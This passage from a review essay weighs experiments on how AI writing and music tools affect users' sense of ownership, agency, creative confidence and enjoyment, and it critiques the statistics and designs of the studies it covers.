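Almost all of the trained musicians' extra drop came between medium and high automation, where they lost 0.62 points more than the novices. Between low and medium, they lost only 0.07 more. This fits He's explanation, because nobody could use much musical skill at the high level. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a trained musician may have heard several things she wanted to fix, but the rule let her fix only one.

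The size of the difference is very uncertain. With 27 people in each group, the 95% interval around 0.69 runs from about zero to 1.4. For agency, He reports strong evidence that automation affected the two groups differently (F = 5.21, p = 0.006), but the means and standard deviations in the same paper give a much weaker result (F of about 2.4, p of about 0.09). For ownership, He reports F = 4.08, but the printed figures give about 1.4. For effort, the same calculation reproduces the published value. So it is fairly clear that full automation reduced effort more for trained musicians, but uncertain whether it also reduced their sense of agency or ownership more.

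### Does less effort lead to less ownership?

He proposes that when the software does more of the composing, the student puts in less effort. In his account, the reduced effort makes the piece feel less like hers, much as the IKEA effect would suggest, and this weaker sense of ownership makes her feel she had less control over making it.

To test the chain, He used mediation analysis, which checks whether one measured variable could carry the effect of another on an outcome. For novices, each step up in automation was associated with 0.47 points less effort, each point of effort with 0.37 points more ownership, and each point of ownership with 0.49 points more agency. Multiplying the three gives a loss of between 0.08 and 0.09 points of agency per step. Novices actually lost about 0.52 points per step, so even if every link is real, the chain accounts for only about a sixth of their loss.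 A shorter route, in which automation lowers ownership directly and lower ownership then reduces agency, accounts for more (0.14 points).

The analysis also assumes that effort affects ownership, which in turn affects agency. The students rated all three in one sitting after the task, and He accepts that the analysis can't establish what happened while they were composing. A student who feels that the software was in charge may conclude that the piece isn't really hers, and then report that she didn't try very hard. The ratings would correlate in the same way. A better test would vary the effort but keep the decisions the same, for example by having two groups make the same musical choices while only one has to enter every note by hand.

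An advertising experiment gives some reason to doubt that effort matters so much. Zong and Lyu (2026), in *Does AI-assisted labor change how earnings are spent?*, had 179 adults in China, most of whom had studied economics or management, write one-line headlines for earphones, a vacuum flask and a portable charger. One group wrote the headlines unaided. A second typed three keywords, chose one of three headlines from a large language model and could edit it freely. The third clicked a button and confirmed whatever headline the model returned.

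Average ownership was 6.01 out of 7 for people who wrote unaided, 4.99 for those who chose and edited, and 2.65 for those who clicked the button. Effort was 5.62, 5.18 and 3.02. Choosing from three headlines lowered ownership by a full point but effort by only 0.44 points, and the drop in effort narrowly missed statistical significance. If a point of effort were worth 0.37 points of ownership, as in He's model, the lower effort would explain about 0.16 points of the lost ownership. Something other than how hard people felt they had worked would have to explain the rest, and an obvious candidate is that they started from words they hadn't written.

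Zong and Lyu's results also raise a problem for any analysis that treats effort and ownership as separate links. Ratings of the two correlated at 0.77. After Zong and Lyu allowed for measurement error, the correlation was 0.87, which means the ratings shared about three quarters of their variation. In He's experiment the correlation was only 0.41, so the problem may be milder there.

The very low ownership in the button group needs some discounting. After each headline, the screen displayed a badge about who had produced it, and different groups saw different badges. When participants later rated their ownership, they may partly have been repeating what the badge had told them. Even so, people who had only clicked a button credited themselves with 31% of the result on average. (People who had written every word themselves claimed only 78%, so these percentages aren't literal.)

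Zong and Lyu mainly wanted to know whether people would spend their pay more freely if they felt they hadn't earned it. Every participant received 10 yuan and could stake any part of it on a gamble. They also chose between a drinks voucher, as a treat, and a more practical phone top-up. All six hypotheses that Zong and Lyu had registered in advance failed. The three groups staked 5.39, 5.72 and 5.80 yuan, differences that could easily be due to chance, and chose the treat about equally often. The sample was large enough to make a medium-sized effect on the gamble unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

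A drop of more than three points in people's sense of ownership made no detectable difference to how they then gambled with 10 yuan. But gambling has little to do with making things. A more informative test would be whether people who feel little ownership of a headline revise it less, leave their name off it, or give it up more readily when a client objects.

### When people can edit as much as they like

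The high-automation group in He's experiment could hardly change the music, and Zong and Lyu's button group couldn't change the headline at all. Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues removed that restriction in an experiment from LMU Munich, *Between the Spark and the System* (2026). They had 400 UK adults play a journalist and produce an article with GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model. In the "augmentation" group, people wrote a draft of around 100 words and could then ask the AI to improve it. In the "automation" group, they entered a title, some keywords and a length, and the AI wrote a draft that they could edit freely.

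Ownership averaged 5.45 out of 7 with augmentation and 3.97 with automation, a difference of about one standard deviation. Role identity, meaning how far participants felt like a journalist while doing the task, averaged 5.14 with augmentation and 4.37 with automation, about half a standard deviation apart. So being allowed to edit an AI's draft doesn't make people feel as much ownership of it as writing the draft themselves. Zwingmann and colleagues don't relate ownership to how much participants changed the draft, so heavy rewriting may close more of the gap than light editing.

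Zwingmann and colleagues expected the gap to be larger when the topic mattered more, so half of the participants wrote about a shortage of teachers and half about pineapple on pizza. The topic made no reliable difference to the gap. They suggest that a session of about 11 minutes may be too short for people to start caring about a task. The difference between the topics was also small, with participants rating writing about the teacher shortage only half a point more meaningful than writing about pizza (5.11 against 4.61).

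Zwingmann and colleagues conclude that automation weakens role identity by lowering ownership. They measured both at the end, as in He's study, and the two scales overlap. On the ownership scale, people rated whether they felt proud of the article, and on the role identity scale, whether they felt proud to take on the role of a journalist. Someone who was pleased with how the session went would probably agree with both.

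Everyone in the Munich experiment used AI, so the experiment can't show whether AI revision lowered ownership compared with writing alone. The experiment in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) included unaided writers. Its 379 participants had 45 minutes to write an argumentative essay or a story of 200 to 250 words, either alone or with different kinds of AI help. According to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), participants felt less ownership when the AI acted as the writer than when it acted as an editor, but they would accept lower pay in exchange for its help.

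For them, the lost ownership may not count as over-reliance, since they seem to have given it up willingly. They might mind more if the piece were a novel.

### Editing a poem and co-writing one

The clearest evidence on self-efficacy, which none of the results so far concern, comes from poetry. McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys (2024), in *Establishing the importance of co-creation and self-efficacy in creative collaboration*, first had 96 people each produce an eight-line poem. Half wrote theirs alone. The other half received a complete AI-generated poem and could change it in any way, including by swapping in alternative lines or deleting it all and starting again.

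Ten published poets then rated the creativity of every poem from 1 to 40 without knowing where it came from. Poems that people had written alone averaged 18.23, AI poems that people had edited 12.55, and unedited AI poems 9.45. The editors scored lower than the people who wrote alone even though they were free to ignore the AI's poem. McGuire and colleagues suspect that people anchor on a finished poem and change too little of it.

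For the second experiment, McGuire and colleagues recruited 152 new people and added a co-writing group. Each co-writer picked a theme from a list of word sets (such as "sorrow, longing, admiration") and wrote the first line. The AI wrote the second, and they took turns until they had eight lines. The co-writers could edit any line at any point.

Creative self-efficacy averaged 4.71 out of 7 for people who wrote alone, 4.62 for those who co-wrote and 3.74 for those who edited. The ratings the poets gave followed the same order, at 15.74, 14.70 and 12.53, and so did people's ratings of their own poems. Co-writers scored reliably higher than editors on all three measures. The gap in self-efficacy was 0.88 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations.

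McGuire and colleagues found no reliable difference between co-writing and writing alone, but with about 50 people in each group, they could easily have missed one. Their results are compatible with co-writing lowering self-efficacy by more than half a point, or the poets' ratings by nearly three points.

The self-efficacy questions were also about the poem people had just finished, and McGuire and colleagues didn't ask how confident people were about writing another. One of the three items was "I was good at coming up with ideas for the poem". Someone given a complete poem had little need to come up with ideas, so a low score may only describe what happened. For the same reason, a co-writer's high score doesn't show that she would be confident starting a poem on her own.

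They also argue that co-writing led to better poems because it raised writers' self-efficacy. Their mediation analysis attributes 0.78 points of the 2.17-point difference between the two groups' ratings to self-efficacy. But the influence could run the other way, since someone who has just written a better poem has good reason to say that she had good ideas.

The AI was a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model much weaker than current chatbots, with a vocabulary of 15,000 words and fixed rules for rhyme. People who edited its poems had to repair work that the poets thought poor. Today's models write far better, and it's hard to guess how that would change the result. Editors might be happier with a poem that needs less repair, or they might feel more useless because they can't see anything to improve.

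Unlike editors, co-writers chose the theme, wrote the opening line and supplied half of the lines, and any of these could explain why the two groups felt differently. Still, the experiment is a good reason to distinguish between kinds of AI help. People felt less capable when they edited the system's finished work, but about as capable as unaided writers when they took turns with the same system.

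### Better work, worse experience

In McGuire and colleagues' experiments, people who edited AI drafts produced worse poems and felt worse about them. AI could also improve the work while making the experience worse, which would be more troubling because people would have a reason to keep using it.

*If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* (Mei, Brewis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 225 students at UK universities. The students had ten minutes to write about 100 words on what they could do in the year 2097 with a printer that can print anything. One group had to use ChatGPT, and the other wasn't allowed to. Before and after the task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they valued and enjoyed creative writing and how much effort and difficulty it involved.

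Overall, the ChatGPT group listed more uses, covered more kinds of use, made fewer language errors, finished sooner and found the work easier. But their ratings of the work's value and their enjoyment of it fell, while the control group's ratings hardly changed.

Mei and colleagues divided the students by whether English was their first language and whether they had used ChatGPT before, and the pattern differed between the groups. Native speakers who had used ChatGPT before showed no reliable change in value, enjoyment, effort or difficulty. ChatGPT made them faster but didn't reliably improve their writing. In two of the other groups, some of the changes in enjoyment and value were also too small or variable to be reliable. The overall decline may therefore depend a good deal on how new the tool is to people.

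The task was also closer to brainstorming than to what most people call creative writing. The instructions asked for as many unique uses as possible, as quickly as possible, and a language model counted them. Its counts agreed well with those of human raters on a sample of 40 texts. The students who said they had left the whole task to ChatGPT got the best scores. They had chosen to work that way, so the comparison isn't a fair test of passive use, but it does show that the scoring rewarded quantity, since 15 ordinary uses would score higher than one very original idea.

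Mei and colleagues didn't measure confidence, agency or ownership. People may enjoy a task less because they feel it isn't theirs, or because pasting chatbot text for ten minutes is dull.

The same trade-off appeared in argumentative writing. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Golub and Molaei, 2024), 131 people each wrote three pieces in random order: one without AI, one with suggestions for the next sentence and one with suggestions for the next paragraph. Paragraph suggestions improved quality and speed, but sentence suggestions did not significantly improve either. People's sense of ownership and satisfaction fell moderately when they wrote with the tools.

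People can also feel less ownership of their work without the work getting better. In *Who Owns the Text?*, the AI help that lowered writers' sense of ownership also made the work feel less demanding, but evaluators rated the texts about the same as unaided ones, or slightly lower when the AI gave generic suggestions.

An experiment at Ca' Foscari University of Venice provides the most careful evidence on the quality of the work, but it did not measure how participants experienced making it. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people, mainly economics students, to write about what they would create if they could create something just by thinking, with a suggested length of 150 words. In one group, 212 people could use a ChatGPT model as much or as little as they liked, while the other 148 had no AI. Four outside readers then rated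 each text's creativity.

Access to ChatGPT raised the average rating by 0.3 to 0.4 points out of 10, depending on what the analysis adjusted for. Between a fifth and a third of the people with access, depending on how they were paid, never sent it a message. These people did no better than the group without AI, so Atzori and colleagues attribute the gain to active use. That is plausible, but people chose whether to use it, and those who didn't may have differed in other ways. Paying people according to their ratings changed neither the ratings nor how much they used the AI.

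Texts that overlapped more with the AI's replies received higher ratings. Ratings also rose with the number of messages people sent, up to about eight, and then fell. Atzori and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that people were exploring and refining ideas instead of just copying. It might also mean that people who send 15 messages are stuck. People sent about three messages on average, so the estimated decline is based on a few heavy users.

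The experiment had no scale for agency or ownership, but at the end participants guessed their own creativity rating and their rank within a group of four, earning €2 for each correct guess. The payment should make these guesses less open to politeness or bravado than questionnaire answers. Atzori and colleagues don't report the results of the guesses. If people with ChatGPT underestimated their ratings more than people without it, that would be good evidence that AI can improve work while making people doubt it, although it wouldn't show what they believed they could write alone.

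### Who gains the most

AI seems to most improve the work of less experienced or less able writers. In Dhillon and colleagues' experiment, paragraph suggestions especially helped people who didn't write regularly. Neuroscience News' *AI Enhances Story Creativity but Risks Reducing Novelty* describes an experiment on short stories in which AI also helped the less creative writers most, although the stories became more alike. In Venice, a short test of creative ability (naming words with meanings as far apart as possible) predicted how highly readers rated texts that people wrote alone, but not texts by people who had access to AI.

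People with less experience also seem more likely to hand over the work. Atzori and colleagues found that participants who owned fewer books, a rough measure of experience, used ChatGPT more and ended up with more of its language in their texts. They suggest that people with many books may feel surer of their own ideas, but they didn't measure confidence. Frequent users of AI also relied on it more. This could be because they had learned to use it well or because they had stopped questioning it.

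The main evidence that beginners lose the least agency comes from He's results, and it is weak. The smaller loss among novices may be due to chance, and even they lost a full point. Experience with the craft also differs from experience with the tool. Mei and colleagues' native speakers who knew ChatGPT were not necessarily good writers, yet their enjoyment held up. A trained musician who has never used a generator might therefore react very differently from a beginner who uses one every day, and none of these experiments compares the two.

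## Experiments that vary when the AI enters and what it helps with

Both beginners and experts can choose when to use AI and what to ask it for. A writer might consult a chatbot before or after she has ideas of her own. She might ask it for ideas and write the sentences herself, or give it her ideas and have it write the sentences. Most experiments that vary these choices are small, and they use arguments, essays and design concepts more often than stories or songs.

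### Thinking first or asking first

For *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 60 people online and gave each person one of two health claims, either that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions or that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Participants had to list as many supporting ideas as they could, using reasoning and general knowledge, without worrying about whether they were factual. This task is closer to planning an essay than to inventing a story.

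Half of the participants could use GPT-4 from the start. The other half had to write and save at least three ideas of their own before they could unlock it. Afterwards, everyone rated the experience on seven-point scales.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Creative self-efficacy, before the task | 5.09 | 5.36 |
| Creative self-efficacy, after the task | 4.63 | 5.30 |
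| Autonomy | 3.42 | 4.40 |
| Ownership | 3.97 | 4.99 |
| Credit to oneself | 3.37 | 4.27 |
| Credit to the AI | 5.37 | 4.23 |

Creative self-efficacy fell by 0.47 points among people who had the AI from the start and barely changed among those who thought alone first. After the task, the two groups differed reliably on all five ratings. Qin and colleagues report an effect of r = −0.496 for ownership. This r is based on ranks, and it means that a randomly chosen person who thought alone first would report more ownership than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 75% of the time. For creative self-efficacy (r = −0.357), the figure is about 68%.

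The result for confidence is weaker than it looks, because the groups differed by 0.27 points at the start and 0.67 at the end. Qin and colleagues tested each group's change separately. One change was statistically significant and the other wasn't, but this doesn't establish that the groups changed by different amounts. The changes differed by 0.41 points, which is at best borderline significant with 30 people in each group.

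The self-efficacy items, like those in McGuire and colleagues' poetry experiment, were about the task people had just done (for example, "I had a lot of good ideas during the task"), so they give little evidence of how confident people would be doing the next one without AI.

The experiment also varied how much people contributed, as well as when they got access to the AI. People who thought first had to supply three ideas, while people with early access could hand in three of GPT-4's. One participant with early access said "The AI did all the writing", while one who thought first used the AI mainly to elaborate on points already on the list. The early group may have reported lower ownership because they accurately judged that they had contributed less. To isolate timing, both groups would need to write three ideas alone and see the same number of AI ideas, in opposite orders.

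Qin and colleagues propose that thinking first gives people more autonomy, which increases ownership, which increases creative self-efficacy, which leads to more ideas. Multiplying their estimates for these four links gives 0.36 extra ideas. People who thought first listed 1.7 more ideas (5.6 against 3.9, which narrowly missed statistical significance), so the chain would explain only about a fifth of that difference. As in the poetry experiment, the last link could also run the other way, with more ideas raising self-efficacy, because people rated their confidence after finishing their lists.

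### Did the early suggestions anchor people?

Anchoring here means that the first suggestion a person sees pulls her later ideas towards it. Design researchers call a similar problem fixation. Suppose someone has to argue that daytime sleepiness is bad for health. Without AI, she might remember an uncle who dozed off at the wheel, which leads her to accidents, then night shifts, then nurses who make mistakes. If she first reads a list from GPT-4 about heart disease, diabetes and depression, those come to mind most easily and lead her to stroke and high blood pressure. The uncle may never occur to her, and she wouldn't notice the loss because she would still feel that she was thinking freely.

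Qin and colleagues explain their results similarly, arguing that an early answer from the AI limits exploration when people should be considering many directions, and does less harm once they have scattered ideas of their own to organise. Older research without AI is mixed. Among the studies Qin and colleagues cite, Kohn and Smith found that seeing other people's ideas during brainstorming made people's own ideas less diverse, but Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer found that early and repeated exposure to examples improved creative work.

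The main evidence for anchoring in the experiment is that the early group's ideas overlapped more with GPT-4's suggestions, with an average score of 0.90 against 0.65 for the group that thought first. But the people who thought first wrote at least three ideas before seeing any suggestions, so they could hardly have copied those ideas from GPT-4. The early group could have scored higher by pasting in suggestions, even if seeing them had no effect on how they thought.

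Another problem with the score is that people who ask GPT-4 more often get higher scores even if they borrow nothing. For each idea, the score takes the similarity to every suggestion the person received, squares these values, adds them up and takes the square root. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each suggestion scores 0.6 if the person received four suggestions and 0.9 if she received nine.

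If early suggestions narrowed people's thinking, one would also expect the early group's ideas to be more alike. They weren't. The difference in diversity was not statistically significant, and the early group's ideas were, if anything, slightly more varied. (GPT-4 may have supplied that variety, so this doesn't rule out anchoring either.)

A randomised trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that AI influences essays more through copying than through anchoring. When the researchers mapped the essays by meaning, those by heavy users of AI formed a small cluster of their own, while those by people who only asked the AI for advice or used it like a search engine stayed closer to unaided essays. If merely reading AI suggestions strongly influenced people's thinking, this second group's essays should have differed more from the unaided ones. However,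 people chose how heavily to use the AI, and those who only consulted it may have had firmer ideas to begin with.

The timing data therefore fit anchoring but don't demonstrate it. McGuire and colleagues suspect that people anchor on a finished AI poem, but their results also fit anchoring without demonstrating it. To test for anchoring directly, researchers could show people randomly assigned suggestions, take the suggestions away, and ask for their own ideas while forbidding copying. Anchoring would have occurred if people's ideas resembled the suggestions they had seen more than those other participants had seen.

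### Help with ideas or help with sentences

In a pilot study, students who used AI for ideas reported more confidence in their writing than students who used it for the text, the opposite of what we would expect if early AI ideas lowered people's confidence. For *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had Korean undergraduates write two 30-minute argumentative essays, on whether recording volunteer hours undermines volunteering and whether liberty depends on law. Some used ChatGPT only for ideas, some only for the text, some for both and some for neither. After each essay, they rated their writing self-efficacy from 0 to 100.

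| Kind of help | Students | Average self-efficacy | Change from first essay to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 2 | 80.1 | +11.1 |
| Sentences | 5 | 76.6 | −5.7 |
| Both | 4 | 82.2 | +0.5 |
| None | 2 | 61.8 | +1.3 |

Song and colleagues recruited 21 students but excluded eight who didn't turn up or didn't follow the procedure, which left two people in the group that seemed to benefit most. The average and standard deviation (16.2) imply that one of them gained about 23 points and the other didn't change. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of −134 to +157 points for the average gain, on a scale where nobody can change by more than 100, so the data don't usefully narrow down how help with ideas affects confidence.

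The same problem affects the group without AI, whose two members averaged roughly 45 and 79. Song and colleagues attribute that group's low average mainly to one participant who was used to writing with AI. All of their confidence intervals for differences between groups included zero.

The decline with sentence help is a little more suggestive, because all five students in that group became less confident. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, all five would have moved in the same direction about one time in 16. But with four groups and several subscales, a result that unusual will often appear by chance. The students may also have been tired when they wrote the second essay, or found its topic harder.

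A pilot like this can supply an idea worth testing. Song and colleagues suggest that students who finished a draft and then saw ChatGPT's polished version judged themselves against it. Most students in the sentence group did give ChatGPT complete drafts to revise instead of asking about particular sentences. The explanation also fits Bandura's view that people learn about their abilities partly by comparison. But Song and colleagues proposed it to account for the students' scores, so the same scores can't also count as a test of it.

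The pilot also collected no rating before the first essay. If a student lost confidence on first seeing ChatGPT's ideas and recovered some of it during the second essay, the pilot would record only the gain. Qin and colleagues measured the change from before the AI was introduced to after a single task, so both results could be correct.

The two studies also differed in the kind of help the AI gave. Students in the pilot's idea group discussed and clarified their ideas with ChatGPT, then wrote the essay themselves, and they said they had written it in their own language. People in the timing experiment received finished ideas and had to produce only a list of ideas. It's plausible that AI ideas harm confidence more when coming up with ideas is the whole task. Neither study tests this, and because the crucial group had only two people, the results may not conflict.

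### Which part feels like the work?

A much larger experiment measured writers' sense of ownership, not their confidence. In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) had 253 people write short essays and varied whether AI helped with planning, drafting or revising. AI help at any stage lowered the sense of ownership, only slightly for planning and most for drafting.

Ownership was lower when the AI had contributed more of the text and more of the ideas. AI drafts brought in significantly more AI ideas than planning help did, even though the drafts were based on people's own outlines. An outline may include "the porter sweeps the platform" but leave open why he is there, what he notices and whether it matters, so whoever writes the paragraph has to decide. A writer who asks only for sentences may therefore leave more of the thinking to the AI than one who asks for ideas.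 Greater AI contributions also improved the essays, so people who wanted to keep ownership had to give up some quality.

*The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, the earlier experiment with both essays and stories, found that writers felt less ownership of both when ChatGPT generated the content. This makes it a bit more likely that Gero and colleagues' result for drafting would also hold for fiction. It is less certain that planning help would be as harmless in fiction, because writers disagree about which part of the work makes it theirs.

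According to *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), earlier research found that academic writers value the ideas and content of a piece, while creative writers value its form and language. The paper also cites a finding that AI help with generating ideas lowers the sense of ownership. Writers interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) expressed both attitudes. One said that "The core part of writing is ideas" and that her ideas remain hers even if ChatGPT organises them. Another felt most ownership "over sentences themselves" and was happy to delegate the structure of academic writing.

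A poet who cares most about word choice might lose much more sense of agency by letting a chatbot replace one adjective than by asking it for a theme. For a thriller writer, the reverse might be true. If so, an average across writers will hide large effects in opposite directions, and researchers should ask participants before the session which decisions they most want to make themselves.

None of this establishes an effect on confidence. In a student survey in *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), writing confidence averaged 3.72 among those who used AI for planning and 3.74 among those who didn't. The averages were the same for drafting. Because students chose whether to use AI, the comparison could hide a harmful effect if more confident students were more willing to use it.

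### Design students who worked alone first

*The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation* by Krajcer, Schut and colleagues (2026) found that students' confidence fell even though they had worked alone before using AI, which counts against the idea that working alone first protects makers. The study followed 35 students on a user experience design course as they developed concepts for shared spaces, such as a meeting place for government, developers and citizens. Over two weeks of homework, each student produced three concepts without generative AI and then three more with ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time. Of the tasks in these experiments, this one is closest to what creative professionals do.

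Before starting, students rated their confidence that they could come up with a creative way to solve the problem, and the median was 4 out of 5. Their median confidence that they had come up with creative ideas was still 4 after they developed concepts unaided, but 3 after they developed concepts with ChatGPT. Median confidence in their design choices also dropped from 4 to 3. These differences remained statistically significant after Krajcer and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

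Students also felt less engaged, stimulated and energetic with ChatGPT. But two professional designers, who didn't know which concepts came from which round, rated the two sets about equally creative. The students' lower confidence doesn't seem to reflect worse work, at least in the designers' judgment.

The fixed order is the main weakness. Krajcer and colleagues put the unaided round first so that ChatGPT's ideas couldn't influence it, but every concept made with ChatGPT was therefore also a student's fourth, fifth or sixth attempt at the same brief. By then the students may have used up their favourite ideas or grown tired of the project. Their median energy rating fell from 3 to 2, but either ChatGPT or the extra homework could have caused the drop. A group that produced all six concepts unaided would have helped to separate these effects.

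The confidence question was also a single item about the ideas a student had just produced. A student who answers 3 may doubt her own creativity, or she may think ChatGPT's concepts were dull. Four of the five students Krajcer and colleagues interviewed were more confident in their unaided ideas and considered the AI-assisted ones less useful or precise, which sounds more like a judgement of the tool than of themselves.

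What the students did with ChatGPT matters. In the timing experiment, people who had thought first could use GPT-4 to extend a list that already contained their own ideas. The design students had to start new concepts, and 30 of the 35 mostly asked ChatGPT for a detailed one, often by pasting in the design question or the brief. Having worked alone the day before may do little for a student's confidence in a concept that ChatGPT writes.

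Comments from users of a tool for writing replies to people who seek mental health support online fit this reading. One participant in *PeerPen* (2026) felt most ownership after writing a reply first and then using the system to strengthen it. Another felt like a cleaner of the system's text and would have preferred to write the reply and have the system clean it up. *PeerPen* concludes that the order of contributions may matter more than their proportion, though these comments come from only a few people.

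### A cycle of dependence?

Krajcer and colleagues also suggest that the drop in confidence could lead to further drops. Designers who rely too much on AI become passive, so they explore less and feel less ownership of the result. This weakens their creative confidence, and they turn to the AI more. One student said everything he had written for months had been "touched by AI in some percentage".

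Krajcer and colleagues found that students' confidence dropped between two rounds of homework, but their data don't cover the rest of the cycle. They call it speculative and drew its arrows as dotted lines because the study can't establish causation. They didn't measure whether the students who lost the most confidence went on to use ChatGPT more, and they collected no student ratings after the second round.

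There is also reason to doubt the last step, because people who lose confidence in their own ideas will turn to AI only if they think its ideas are better. Most of the interviewed students thought ChatGPT's ideas were worse, which suggests they would use it less. Better models could change this, since ChatGPT 3.5 is far behind what students can use now. A student who finds the AI's concepts better than her own has more reason to doubt herself and to keep asking it for ideas.

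To test for a cycle, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and repeatedly measure how much they rely on AI and how confident they are in working without it. They could then check whether a drop in a person's confidence comes before a rise in their reliance, and whether that rise comes before a further drop in confidence.

### Three short replies or as many as you like

Makers could also use AI at any stage but get less help from it. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 24 students into three groups of eight. Each student wrote a short essay on whether students should choose subjects that interest them over ones likely to lead to jobs. One group had no AI. The second could send three requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with replies of up to 100 words. The third had unlimited access.

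Christenson and colleagues asked students whether they would submit the essay as their own work. Five of the eight students in the limited group (62.5%) said yes, compared with two of the eight in the unlimited group (25%). The other six students in the unlimited group were unsure, and one student in the limited group said no. If access made no difference, a gap in yes answers at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 31% of the time.

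The question is also an odd measure of ownership, because a student may feel that an essay is hers and still worry that handing it in would break the rules. Graders found no reliable difference in quality between the three groups' essays.

Most students in both AI groups began writing on their own and used the AI mainly near the end, so timing probably doesn't explain the gap, if there is one. The number of requests may not explain much of it either, since students with unlimited access sent only 4.5 on average, compared with 2.5 in the limited group. The replies differed more, because Christenson and colleagues had instructed the limited chatbot to give general guidance and encourage students to develop their own ideas, while the unlimited one would write whatever a student asked for.

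Simply restricting access can still raise people's sense of ownership. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot with a timer that locked people out, and ownership ratings rose by 1.21 on a five-point scale. One participant explained, "I just wrote it myself." To find out whether limiting the amount or the kind of help matters, a researcher could give one group three replies of any kind and another group unlimited replies that offer only guidance, then compare how much each group feels the essay is their own.

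## Experiments that take the AI away again

Most of the ratings in the experiments so far describe a piece that people had just made with AI. To learn how the same people would feel starting a new piece later without it, researchers have to take the AI away, give everyone another task and ask for ratings again.

Like any test for lost ability, these experiments also need a group that works without AI throughout and, ideally, a test before anyone gets the AI. Even then, people who used AI may do worse on the second task, without it, because they find the work duller after seeing how fast a machine does it, rather than because they have become less able. Researchers therefore also need to ask about confidence and boredom.

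### Pasting first, then writing by hand

Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment in which Lee, Yin, Jia and Wakslak used this design to study confidence. They recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management, and gave them writing tasks like the ones they do at work. For the first task, one group wrote without AI, a second developed their own ideas with an AI tool, and a third copied and pasted the AI's response. Everyone then did the second task without AI.

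After each task, participants rated their self-efficacy, their ownership of the text, how meaningful the work felt, their enjoyment, and their satisfaction with the result. Lee and colleagues defined self-efficacy as confidence in completing a task without AI, which few of the other experiments measured.

After the first task, ownership was nearly 20% lower among people who had pasted AI output than among those who had written by hand, and self-efficacy and meaning were nearly 10% lower. People who had used AI collaboratively did not differ meaningfully from those who had written by hand. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 408 people, also found that AI use lowered ownership and meaning, though less among people who were satisfied with their jobs.

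After the second task, self-efficacy and meaning were still lower in the group that had pasted. Their satisfaction changed much more. Pasting had at first raised enjoyment and satisfaction by up to 29% compared with writing by hand. Once they had to write for themselves, their satisfaction with the result fell to 21% below that of people who had written by hand all along. The drop was smaller among people who had collaborated with the AI.

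A 10% drop in a rating is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. Suppose the people who wrote by hand averaged 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. A score 10% lower would be 4.95, a difference of 0.55 points. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 6, that difference would be a drop of about 12%.

The finding on collaborative use also does not rule out a modest effect. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around 90 people, and the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two of them would extend about 0.3 standard deviations either way. Collaboration could therefore lower unaided confidence by a quarter of a standard deviation without the experiment detecting it.

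### Why did confidence stay low?

Penn State presents the lasting drop as a sign that people can't easily undo the damage by going back to working without AI. One further task is weak evidence for that. The whole session took 20 to 30 minutes, so participants answered the second set of questions perhaps 15 minutes after the first, and some may have repeated their earlier answers from memory. On Bandura's account, rebuilding confidence takes mastery experience, and one piece of writing provides very little of it, especially if the writer is unhappy with the result.

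One possible reason the people who had pasted the AI's text felt less capable is that their own writing looked poor next to the polished text they had just seen. But the people who collaborated with the AI had also seen its writing, and their confidence held up, so comparison alone can't easily explain the result.

Practice might also explain the difference in confidence. When the second task began, people in the manual group had just written something similar, while people who had pasted AI text had not. The people who pasted might have felt just as unsure if they had spent the first ten minutes watching television. A group that did something unrelated first would have shown whether pasting AI text is worse for confidence than not writing at all.

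The third explanation is that the instruction itself was discouraging. Yin suggests that people who paste feel they aren't needed, because they see that AI can do the task and might replace them. An employee could well feel this way if her boss tells her to paste a chatbot's answer into a report, but she may not if she chooses to paste a reply to a dull email to get back to a report she cares about.

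Lee and colleagues had good reason to impose passive use. If they had let people choose, those who already doubted their writing might have pasted more, and the experiment would have found low confidence among people who pasted even if pasting had no effect. A compromise would be to ask people how they prefer to work, assign them at random anyway, and check whether pasting does less harm to those who would have chosen it.

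Having to write without AI may also lower confidence. In Song and colleagues' small study, Korean students reported anxiety and uncertainty when they had less AI help. A communications manager who uses a chatbot every day might feel the same when an experimenter tells her to write without one. If so, the manual group's confidence was lower than it would otherwise have been, and the comparison understates the effect of passive use.

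### More control and more boredom

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, confidence stayed low after people stopped using AI. People's sense of control seems to recover much faster. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people in total. Participants did ordinary professional tasks, such as drafting emails, writing Facebook posts and brainstorming, with or without generative AI, then did a different task without it.

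AI improved the first piece of work, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. People felt less in control while they worked with AI, and more in control again once they worked alone. But their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by an average of 20%, according to Wu and colleagues' own summary in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. People who worked without AI on both tasks stayed about the same.

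This is a good reason to treat agency and confidence separately. A person working without AI knows she is making the decisions, so her sense of control should return at once. But she may still doubt that her decisions are any good, and Wu and colleagues' main measures (control, motivation and boredom) don't cover that.

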